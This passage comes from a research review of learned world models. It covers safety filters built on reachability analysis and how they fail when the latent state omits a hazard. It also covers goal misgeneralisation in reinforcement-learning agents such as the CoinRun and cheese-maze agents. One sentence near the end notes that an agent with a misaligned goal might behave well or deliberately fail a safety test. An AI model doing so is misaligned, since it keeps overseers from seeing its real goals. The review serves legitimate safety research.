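where f and the gₖ are learned functions of the latent state. If gₖ is higher on the far side of a one-way door, then going back costs more than going through. The rest of the model is LeWorldModel, with an added loss for predictions several steps ahead.

The labels count the steps a recorded agent took, which can be more than the shortest path requires. If the agent wanders for 30 steps and ends up five steps from where it began, the label is 30. Bai and Xiong therefore rely on the order of the costs more than their size. Step counts can also be misleading in random environments. If a jump reaches a ledge once in ten attempts, only the successful jump gives a step count for reaching the ledge, so the ledge may seem closer than it is. The paper's shortest-path argument assumes that each action has a fixed result.

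The model was tested on 50 episodes of each of four tasks, with goals 25 steps away, and the results were averaged over ten runs of the planner.

| Task | LeWorldModel | New model, directed cost | New model, Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 97.4% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| Reaching with a two-joint arm | 96.0% | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 83.6% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Moving a cube | 68.0% | 77.0% | 82.2% |

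The perfect score in TwoRoom is only a small improvement, because LeWorldModel had already almost solved the task at this distance. Singh and You et al. found serious failures in LeWorldModel when goals were 50 to 100 steps away, but Bai and Xiong didn't test those distances. The gain with the cube is much larger. It came mostly from how the new training shaped the latent space, since plain Euclidean distance worked better than the directed cost after that training.

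In the block-pushing task, the directed cost followed the order of events more closely than Euclidean distance in latent space did (a rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.79), but planning with it succeeded far less often. Almost all of its failures came after the agent had touched the block, when it had to adjust the block's position and angle precisely. Bai and Xiong conclude that this stage depends on fine local geometry, which Euclidean distance preserves better. Switching to Euclidean distance near the block helped, but still did worse than using it throughout.

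None of these benchmarks contains a truly irreversible step. Removing the directed part of the cost lowered success at pushing the block, but that is indirect evidence. A direct test would put an irreversible step on an otherwise attractive route and compare symmetric and directed costs in otherwise identical models.

### A map measured in effort

A latent space can be both metric and relevant to goals if its distances measure how far the agent must travel to reach a goal. In the earlier grid with the goal behind a wall, this space would separate S from G by the length of the detour. Unlike the value code, it would also keep S and F apart, because the agent might have to travel from one to the other. When the goal changes, the agent can keep the same map and measure distances to a different point.

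Such a map is relevant to goals only through the costs it includes. Destrade et al. and Bai and Xiong count only steps, so an eight-step route across a hot stove is shorter than a ten-step route around it. If entering the stove's cell cost 20 instead of 1, the direct route would cost 27 and the detour would be shorter. The distances would still form a quasimetric, but they would now reflect the stove. Someone would have to know about the stove and set its cost, or the agent would have to learn that cost from experience.

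## Can a representation of geometry alone keep an agent safe?

Leaving hazards such as the hot stove out of the map can be an advantage. If the map records only where things are and how they move, a designer can specify the hazards in a separate component and change them later without retraining the map. That component could be a cost function or a safety filter, which overrides any proposed action that it predicts will lead to failure. A filter checks only whether the agent is heading for a failure that somebody has specified, not whether the agent has the right goal.

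This works only if the map contains everything the hazard depends on. For collisions, it usually can.

### Stopping before a wall

Suppose a robot is moving towards a wall on a grid. At each step it can raise or lower its speed by one cell per step, or keep it the same, and then it moves. If it brakes fully from a speed of 3, it moves two more cells, then one, then stops. With only two free cells before the wall, it will crash whatever it does, although it hasn't touched anything yet. At a speed of 1, it could stop at once from the same position.

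Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, a method from control theory, finds these doomed states. The designer supplies a margin ℓ(s), a number that is negative in any state that counts as a failure. Here the margin is simply d. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin the agent will ever have from state s onward if it does its best to avoid failure. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives the equation it satisfies:

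V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) },

where f(s, a) is the state that follows action a. An ordinary value function adds up rewards, so a large reward later can make up for an accident now. The safety value takes a minimum instead, so nothing can make up for an accident.

For the robot, V = d − v(v − 1)/2, where d is its distance from the wall in cells and v is its speed. Two cells from the wall, V is 2 at a speed of 1 and −1 at a speed of 3. The states with negative V form what *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) calls the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which no policy can avoid failure.

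A filter built on V can supervise any policy or a human operator. It predicts the state that the proposed action leads to and allows the action if V is above a small threshold there. Otherwise it substitutes the action that leads to the highest V. If the robot were five cells from the wall and kept its speed of 3, it would end up two cells away with V = −1, so the filter brakes. The robot then moves two cells, and V is 2.

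The filter needs the robot's speed as well as its position, so a floor plan alone is not enough even here. But neither quantity depends on the robot's goal. If the wall were a harmless curtain, the designer would change the margin and recompute V, and the robot's representation could stay the same.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, tested how much of this still holds when the state is the latent state of a learned world model. Their simulated car moved at a constant speed, could only steer, and had to avoid a circular obstacle. This problem can be solved exactly, so they could pick 250 starting states from which a perfect controller avoids a crash. A learned filter that used the car's true position and heading prevented a crash in 246 of these cases. One that used the latent state, computed from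 camera images and the heading, prevented a crash in 240.

This world model was trained alongside a failure classifier, which may have shaped its latent state. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) trained theirs without failure labels. A user could specify a hazard afterwards with a picture of the car in a forbidden place, and the filter steered the car away from states close to the one pictured. It kept the car safe from 92% of starting states, averaged over many hazards. A filter trained for one fixed hazard scored 91% on that hazard, so the model trained without failure labels did no worse here and was much more flexible.

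Raw similarity between latent states was a poor measure of closeness, though. When the filter relied on it, it classed 48% of unsafe states as safe. This fell to 8% when the team added a small network that had learned from the car's true positions how close two states were. Singh found the same weakness in using latent distance as a cost function for planning. The added network's output preserved the car's position but not its heading, and a filter that used this output alone kept the car safe from just 50% of starting states.

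### Spills and falling blocks

A margin for spilling a bag of sweets is hard to write down, so Nakamura and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise failures from the latent state and used its output as the margin. They then estimated V by reinforcement learning inside the world model, so the robot could learn to avoid spills without causing more of them.

In one simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others. It was allowed to touch and tilt them but not knock them over. It knocked one over in 36% of runs without the filter and in 20% with it. In one failed run, the classifier detected the failure only at step 28, after the blocks had fallen. The safety value had already turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

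On a real robot, a policy that lifted an open bag of Skittles from the wrong end spilled some in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled some in four, and in three of those only one sweet fell out. The filter didn't interfere with a better policy. The team used a general-purpose image encoder without retraining it for this task, so a latent state not designed for safety can contain enough information to prevent many spills.

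But the team had to record 150 spills and label the images by hand. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict. The filter failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer than the Skittles bags.

### When two situations share a code

A safety filter that relies on a neutral map can fail when the map gives different states the same code. Let φ(s) be the code for state s, and suppose the filter decides using only the code and the proposed action. If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), the filter must make the same decision about an action in both states. If the action is safe in s₁ but causes an accident in s₂, that decision is wrong in one of them. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) note in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that this also applies to classifiers, safety values and monitors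 that look for prediction errors, as long as they read only the code and the action.

Suppose 1,000 situations have the same code, and going forward is dangerous in 100 of them. A filter that sees only the code can allow the move every time, which causes 100 failures, or refuse it every time, which blocks 900 safe moves. Tossing a coin would give about 50 failures and 450 needless refusals. If a failure is more than nine times as bad as a needless refusal, the filter's best option is to refuse every time. More training wouldn't help, because the filter's input is the same in the dangerous situations as in the safe ones.

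A better code lets the filter refuse fewer safe actions. If a new code separates 600 of the safe situations from the rest, the filter can block every failure while refusing only 300 safe actions.

Remembering earlier codes could also help the filter distinguish situations that have the same current code, but not in every system. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct one in which even a perfect memory does not help. In a simplified version, the state has two parts, x₁ and x₂, and the encoder keeps only x₁. The system is safe while 1 − x₁ − x₂ is at least zero. Without intervention, x₁ stays at 0, while x₂ grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) every minute unless it starts at exactly 0. The system therefore stays safe if x₂ starts at 0, but becomes unsafe after 4.6 minutes if x₂ starts at 0.01. Because x₁ is 0 throughout both runs, the filter cannot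 distinguish them from the history of codes. The world model also predicts x₁ perfectly, so there is no prediction error to raise an alarm.

However, many omissions are harmless. A code can leave out the colour of the floor, because safety doesn't depend on it. It can also leave out a disturbance that dies away, provided the filter keeps a large enough margin. If x₂ affected how x₁ moves, an observer could work out x₂ from that movement, though measurement noise would make this hard if the effect were small. Even a growing hidden quantity is tolerable if the harm it can do has a limit.

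The paper measures the effect of an omission by how far true safety can fall among reachable states with the same code, and calls this the fiber defect. For example, if a code indicates three metres of clearance but the true clearance could be anything from one metre to three, the defect is two metres. If no code has a larger defect, a filter can keep the robot safe by never letting the indicated clearance drop below two metres, plus an allowance for errors in the world model. However, the robot will sometimes stop much earlier than it has to. In the system with x₁ and x₂, the defect is infinite, so no margin is large enough.

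### When the camera can't see the hazard

A filter can lack information for different reasons, which need different remedies. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies hazards that a robot's colour camera doesn't show. In the first task, a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax went above 72°C. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials when it had a thermal camera as well as the colour camera, but left it on the hotplate in 17 of 20 when it had only the colour camera.

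They call this an estimation gap, because the robot can't tell whether its current state is safe. To detect such gaps in advance, they propose a measure of safety observability based on mutual information. If Y is the label "safe" or "unsafe" and X is the observation, the measure is

I(Y; X) / H(Y) = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the observation. It is 0 if the observation reveals nothing about safety and 1 if it settles the question. The colour camera scored 0.22 and the thermal camera 0.80. Ordinary accuracy, at 87% and 97%, made the colour camera look much better than it was.

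The team estimated this score with a linear probe on the encoder's output, so a low score could mean that the camera didn't capture the information, that the encoder dropped it, or that the encoder kept it in a form a linear probe can't decode. Training a separate network on the raw images would help distinguish these explanations. For the wax, the camera probably didn't capture the temperature, which is visible only through melting.

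The second task was pouring from an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera shows a spill clearly once it happens (safety observability was 0.96). But it can't show whether the bottle is full, so the world model can't predict whether tilting it will cause a spill. Kim and colleagues call this a prediction gap. Their diagnostic gives the model a short history, runs it forward 16 steps without further images, and checks whether it predicts the right safety label. Overall scores were almost the same with and without a touch sensor on the gripper. But where the two models disagreed, the one with touch was right about three times as often.

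In a separate test with full bottles, the camera-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. To compensate, the team used conformal calibration, which uses a set of known failures to set the filter's threshold so that only a chosen share of them, here 12%, get through. The same rate should hold on average for new failures, provided they come from the same kind of situation.

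| Sensors | Poured when the bottle was full | Poured when the bottle was empty |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

With either filter, the real robot spilled at close to the target rate. But the camera-only filter treated full and empty bottles almost alike and blocked 82% of harmless pours. The same trade-off appeared in the 1,000 situations.

### When the encoder drops the hazard

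An encoder can also discard a visible hazard. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian steered a ball through a small U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. The block appeared in the camera images, but not in the readings of the ball's position and velocity. A filter checked each proposed action and braked if it rejected one.

To test whether the world model's latent state included the block, the team made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The filter made the same decision in both scenes of every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and allowing it in the other 116. The encoder had received the block's position but kept almost no trace of it. It had learned to predict the next latent state and to infer the ball's actions, and apparently neither task required the block's position.

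The team then compared three ways of using safety labels. The first trains a classifier on the latent state of an unchanged world model. The second adds the labels to the world model's own training. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder for the filter, using only the labels.

The overlap between safe and dangerous actions measures how much refusal each type of latent state would force on a simple filter. It is calculated by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells, then counting the share of safe actions that are in a cell with at least one dangerous action. A filter that makes one decision per cell has to refuse at least this share of safe actions to block every recorded hazard. The overlap was 96–97% for the unchanged world model and 94–96% with labels added to its training, but only 44–46% for the separate encoder. The exact values depend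 on cell size, but the separate encoder also had the lowest overlap with larger and smaller cells.

The filters the team ran could make finer distinctions than one decision per cell. The team calibrated each filter to let through 2% of hazards. They also ran one that read the true state from the simulator, including the block's position.

| What the filter reads | Safe actions refused | Block hazards allowed | Goals reached | Runs ending at a wall | Runs ending at the block |
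|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | – | – | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| True state | 26% | not given | 74% | 3% | 0% |
| Unchanged world model | 30% | 15% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| World model trained with labels | 32% | 12% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 16% | 3% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

The first two columns come from recorded random actions, and the others from runs in which a planner tried to reach a goal. With the unchanged world model, the filter allowed about 2% of all hazards, as intended, but 15% of those caused by the block. A filter can therefore meet its guarantee for hazards on average and still protect poorly against the kind that the code leaves out. This filter's refusals also nearly halved the number of goals the planner reached.

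Adding labels to the world model's training changed little, perhaps because the labels competed with its other objectives, although the team didn't test this. The experiment used only one simple maze and one training run for each version of the world model. The calibration used random actions, so its guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the actions a planner chooses.

Missing geometry caused this failure. The hazard was a block in the ball's path, which is purely geometric, and the filter that used the true state never let the ball hit it. A latent state that tracks the agent's own position well may still represent the rest of the environment poorly.

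### When the model can't predict the danger

Even if the latent state contains everything relevant about the present, the world model may be wrong about what happens next. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a world model was trained without examples of a car entering one of two forbidden regions. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that region, the car jumped to a safe place elsewhere in the image. A filter that relies on this prediction will let the car go in.

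Their remedy is to count unfamiliar situations as failures. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much these disagree, after subtracting the randomness that each network expects. If the disagreement u exceeds a threshold ε, the margin becomes negative even when the predicted state looks safe. The new margin is

min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where z is the latent state and κ is a positive scaling factor. The safety value then steers the agent away from known failures and from situations the model doesn't understand.

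In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. It failed in 41% of 1,000 runs with no filter, 30% with an ordinary latent filter and 20% with the uncertainty-aware one. The share of runs that neither failed nor finished rose from 1% to 8%. A cruder measure of uncertainty, which didn't subtract expected randomness, cut failures slightly further, to 18%, but left 28% of runs unfinished.

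Disagreement between networks reveals errors only if their errors differ. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on an ordinary simulated road surface and then added a slippery area where the car travelled 1.5 times as fast. The networks still agreed with one another, though all were wrong. Filters that relied on disagreement or other internal signals let the car hit an obstacle.

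Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next image. If the recent errors have been large, it uses the lowest safety value among all latent states within a larger distance of the next prediction. In the slippery area, the errors grew and the filter steered away in time. This approach needs errors to appear before the accident, so it can't help if the first bad prediction is fatal. It also can't detect a hidden quantity like x₂, which causes no prediction errors.

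### How far better state information goes

A defender of neutral maps can reply that most of these failures come from incomplete maps. If the robot has a thermal camera or a touch sensor, and the encoder keeps the block, the filter works without anybody building a goal into the representation. The results with thermal and touch sensors support this, as do the results for the filter with the true state. A neutral map can also be better prepared for new hazards. For example, a code that already records the stove's heat is ready for a penalty that somebody adds later.

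Extra sensors can help even if the robot has them only during training. Kim and colleagues trained another world model that received colour images but had to predict thermal images as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, compared with three for the original colour-only model. The new model had apparently learned from predicting heat that lifting the pan cools the wax. But without a thermal camera, its filter couldn't measure the wax's temperature, so it lifted the pan too early and at less consistent temperatures than the filter that had one.

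The reply is weaker when nobody knows which information is missing. If designers know that an important quantity is uncertain, they can allow for it. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026), for example, has the filter track the robot's uncertainty about its state and enlarges the unsafe set accordingly. But a learned latent state may lack a variable altogether, in which case the filter cannot track uncertainty about it. Kim and colleagues chose a thermal camera because they already knew that heat was the danger, so although their representation had no goal built into it, their choice of sensor depended on what mattered for safety.

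A filter must be able to use the information in a map, so recording everything is not a complete solution either. In the maze, the true state and the proposed action fully determine whether the ball will hit something. Yet a small classifier given the true state rejected 26% of safe actions, while the same kind of classifier given the separate safety encoder's output rejected 16%. A larger classifier or more data might remove this difference, and in the runs with a planner, the ball reached its goal about equally often with either filter. Still, when data is limited, a complete description can be harder to use than one that already separates safe situations from dangerous ones.

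Adding state information only partly fixes prediction failures. A friction sensor would help the car on the slippery road only if the model had also learned how friction affects the car's movement, which requires experience of slippery surfaces. Even a complete map doesn't define what counts as a failure. In these studies, people defined failure by specifying the radius of an obstacle, a temperature limit, a picture of a forbidden place or hand-labelled images of spilled sweets.

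## Does representing what matters for the task make an agent safer?

A neutral map leaves people to define what counts as a failure. The alternative is to let training shape the representation so that it marks whatever matters for the task. This sounds safer, since an agent that represents the stove as important seems more likely to stay away from it. But it can also go wrong, for the following reasons:

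1. To choose safely, an agent has to rank the outcomes of its actions.
2. To rank them, it needs features that bear on harm.
3. Training makes a feature salient when the feature helps to predict reward.
4. So training may drop a feature that bears on harm if the reward left it out, and may keep a stand-in that merely occurred alongside reward.

The claim about ranking is too strong for familiar situations. The kitchen robot that stores only the best action in each cell avoids the hot stove without comparing outcomes, because whoever computed its actions had already compared them. A safety filter can also do the ranking, and it needs only two ranks, safe and unsafe. But an unforeseen situation has no stored answer, so the agent or its filter has to tell a better outcome from a worse one.

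An agent can avoid some harms by using features that are only indirectly related to them. For example, a robot that avoids anything that glows will avoid a glowing stove, but not one that has stopped glowing and is still hot. If an agent represents a harmful situation and a harmless one identically, no ranking based on that representation can place one above the other.

Most of the disagreement is about which features an agent keeps after training. One reply is that a system trained to predict everything it sees, or to serve many goals, keeps far more than a single reward requires. The theorem on broad goals supports this only for features that some of the goals depend on. Training on prediction doesn't guarantee that a feature is kept either, since the world model that lost track of a visible block was trained that way. Even if an agent keeps a feature, it may not act on it.

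### Agents that run past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. The agents in these demonstrations had learned a stand-in for the rewarded goal.

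To distinguish this from incompetence, the team compares two explanations of an agent's path τ. The probability of the path if the agent is pursuing some reward function R is

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R),

where η(R) is the prior probability of that reward function. A similar sum, p_dev(τ), covers policies that pursue nothing in particular. Goal misgeneralisation requires low reward and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). In a small grid, the method gave a probability of over 99.9% that a policy heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal. It gave 7% for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random when its starting point changed. These sums are impractical to compute in larger environments, so for video games the team had to propose a likely goal and test it.

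The best-known case is CoinRun, a game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

Success rates can hide this failure, because an agent that ignores the coin will often reach it by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

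Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's critic, the part of the network that estimates value during training. In 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference. The team then made the end wall permeable. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, and its estimates peaked just before it. But the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, because its policy had learned to move right.

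Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking improved performance, but agents whose requests were based on their internal state asked only after making a mistake. Further investigation suggested that the internal state "does not represent the coin at all". This fits the argument, because as long as the coin was always at the end of the level, an agent could ignore it without performing worse.

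In this game, misgeneralisation fell sharply when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of a level could handle coins placed anywhere in the level.

### A maze agent that tracks the cheese but may ignore it

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, got a different result with a maze agent that Langosco's team had trained. The agent was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 squares, but in testing it could be anywhere.

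The informative mazes have a fork where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. In about 5,200 of these, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time and otherwise usually headed towards the corner. A statistical model using three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. Among mazes with the same number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the agent was more likely to go for the cheese if it was closer in a straight line. So its pursuit of the cheese seems to depend partly on straight-line distance, which ignores walls.

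The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16×16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. The team picked out by eye 11 channels whose positive activations followed the cheese, and replaced their activations with those from other mazes. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's location, though they also carry some other information.

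When the team set a single activation in one channel to +5.5, out of 32,768 activations at that layer, the agent often went towards the corresponding part of the maze. They measured this with the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to each target. In 13×13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Because these are probabilities per move, an agent with a constant probability of 0.65 would follow a ten-move path exactly only about 1% of the time, although it could still arrive by correcting its mistakes. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

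The team also computed a "cheese vector", the difference between activations with and without cheese in a maze. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it had no effect, so such vectors evidently can't be used to both strengthen and weaken a goal.

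This is fairly good evidence that an agent can represent the intended target and still pursue something else. Even after an edit, the agent sometimes ignored the marked location, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese. But the channels might track the cheese less well in mazes where the agent ignores it. Comparing how well they track it in those mazes and in mazes where the agent goes for it would show whether the agent has a weak representation or a different goal.

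Differences in training may explain why the maze agent tracked its target and the CoinRun agent apparently didn't. The mouse had to find the cheese within a 25-square region, whereas the CoinRun agent could reach the coin just by going to the end of the level. Langosco's team also trained a maze agent with the cheese always in the corner square. If this explanation is right, that agent should have weaker cheese channels or none.

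### Why a wrong goal survives training

These early experiments used small networks. Later work explains more about when an agent keeps pursuing a stand-in for the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers training in which the stand-in conflicts with the intended goal in a share α of levels. If returns are between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the stand-in everywhere loses at most α on average. Training that stops within ε of the best average return can therefore end with this policy whenever α ≤ ε. For example, if 1% of mazes have cheese away from the corner, always going to the corner lowers the average return by at most 0.01.

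Their remedy is to train the agent to minimize regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. An adversary keeps choosing levels with high regret, so an agent that always goes to the corner gets more mazes with the cheese elsewhere. In theory, any policy within ε of the best possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average return on any mix of the available levels.

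In practice, standard training needed about 10% conflicting levels in two of three grid games and 1% in the third. The regret-based methods all succeeded with 1% conflicting levels in the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner. With exact regrets, the team's most flexible method worked at every positive share they tried, down to one conflicting level in 100,000. But with estimated regrets, the same method did worse than standard training in a game where the agent had to collect keys and open chests.

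The method also assumes that the reward is right in the conflicting levels. If the reward doesn't penalise touching the hot stove, touching it adds no regret, so the adversary can't detect the problem. The method can therefore remove a misleading stand-in, but it can't teach the agent to avoid a harm that the reward leaves out.

Which stand-in an agent learns also depends on its earlier training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, with either one goal or two in succession. They then gave the agents a choice between two objects, using 276 pairs. The choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted which one the agents chose more often in 89.7% of held-out pairs. Shape generally mattered more than colour, whereas in one of Langosco's mazes an agent trained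 to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. We therefore can't predict from the reward alone which feature an agent will follow.

Brown and Young model an object's value as the sum of its features' values. Training raises the goal object's value to a fixed level. In the simplest version of the model, training divides this increase among the goal's features in proportion to the square of their salience, which is how readily training attaches value to them. Suppose the fixed level is 1, every shape has salience 2, every colour has salience 1, and all values start at zero.

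| Training | Value of cross | Value of red | Value of black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Black cross only | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

After the first goal, the agent already values crosses at 0.80, so the second goal can add only 0.20, and black gets 0.04. Red keeps its value although it no longer brings reward. The real agents showed both effects. This is a concern for any plan to correct a wrong goal with later training, because when a stand-in feature already brings reward, there is little pressure to learn the right one.

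Brown and Young fitted the full model only to agents with one training stage, but it also predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well, so order probably explains only a small part of the differences between agents. The study used one network design, and because it measured choices, it can't show whether the agents represented features they didn't value.

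### Who decides what is relevant?

A person or a language model can choose the features instead of leaving the choice to a reward. In *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) turn a scene into a list of objects and ask GPT-4 which ones matter for an instruction. They then mask everything else out of the image and train a robot from demonstrations using the masked images.

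In 13 simulated scenarios, robots trained this way needed fewer demonstrations than robots trained by ordinary imitation and coped better with new colours and distracting objects. People spent much less time on the process than when they chose the features themselves.

The scenarios included sweeping a block without touching a pan. The instruction mentions the pan, so the language model can identify it as relevant. The team points out that a policy will fail if the mask removes something the policy needs. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks a robot to throw away a can but doesn't say that it should avoid electronics. The mask then hides a drill or a laptop in the robot's path, so the robot can't learn to go around it.

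Their solution looks for pairs of demonstrations in which the person behaved differently even though the masked scenes are the same. The mask must have removed something that mattered to the person. The system uses a language model to suggest a preference that could explain the difference. If the language model is uncertain, the system asks the person.

In nine simulated scenarios, this tended to work better than masking from the instruction alone, but the improvement was statistically significant in only four. In a study with 12 people, policies that used their stated preferences did significantly better than policies that ignored them. The team also tested the method on Spot, a four-legged robot. After demonstrations of going around a drill but straight over a shirt, Spot went around a laptop, which wasn't in the demonstrations.

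This approach can recover an unstated preference only if somebody's behaviour reveals it. If no demonstration includes a hazard, there is no difference in behaviour to explain. The more recent summaries that Chittepu and colleagues found by search have a related weakness, since the search would tend to drop information about a hazard that never reduced the agent's success in training.

A designer can mark the important features without deleting the rest, though. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues also tested a version that gave the robot both the masked image and the original. This version also handled new colours and distractors better than ordinary imitation did. Keeping the original image looks like the safer choice because the robot can still learn about a hazard that the mask missed, but it can also learn to rely on a misleading stand-in in that image.

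### What a readout of the goal could add

An agent that wants the cheese and an agent that wants the corner behave identically while the cheese is in the corner. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* adds that a system with a misaligned goal might behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, because that serves its goal. With a reliable readout of the goal, overseers could find the problem before deployment and know which situations to test.

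In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), researchers trained an agent whose policy was a short decision tree, and it solved a grid with a goal and some lava. They could see from the tree that the agent had learned a rule that worked only for that layout. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They call this goal misgeneralisation, although getting stuck looks more like a failure of skill under Langosco's definition. The researchers knew what to test because they had read the policy. They could trust what they read because the tree was the whole policy, which isn't true of a probe on a neural network.

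Present methods don't provide a comparable readout for neural networks. An overseer who decoded the cheese's position from the maze agent could easily conclude that the agent was pursuing the cheese, even as it walked to the corner. The critic in CoinRun would also mislead an overseer, since the policy ran straight past the place the critic valued most. And if an agent's activations don't represent the coin, a monitor that reads only those activations can't raise an alarm about it.

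A useful goal readout would have to predict what the agent does when possible goals conflict, and do so better than simple observations of its behaviour. For the maze agent, that means beating the 82.4% accuracy that Mini and colleagues got from three distances without looking inside the network. The study of GPT-OSS-20B doesn't meet this standard either, because patching failed to show that the decoded map guides the agent, and the probe results didn't show why the agent sometimes fetched a useless key.

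Editing activations can also work in much newer systems than the maze agent. *RoboIRS* (2026) reports that steering the activations of π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy, raised average success on a set of simulated tasks from 44.4% to 66.2%. The researchers chose the strength of the edit separately for each task and left out settings where the robot almost always failed or almost always succeeded. They looked for activations related to success or failure, which could reflect a better grip as easily as a different goal. The result shows that such edits can improve behaviour, but not that the edited activations represent the robot's goal.

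The same caution applies to hazards. A robot that represents which objects are fragile could use the information to protect them or to smash them. Conversely, the kitchen robot with four codes avoids the hot stove without representing it as a hazard. If overseers find a representation of the stove's heat in an agent's activations, they know only that the agent could take the heat into account.

To find out whether the agent is disposed to avoid a hot stove, researchers could add the activation pattern for one at an empty cell and see whether the agent goes around it. They could then lengthen the detour or increase the reward on the other side to see when the agent stops avoiding the cell. The test would need many layouts because the maze agent's pursuit of cheese changed with distance, and an agent's avoidance of stoves might too.
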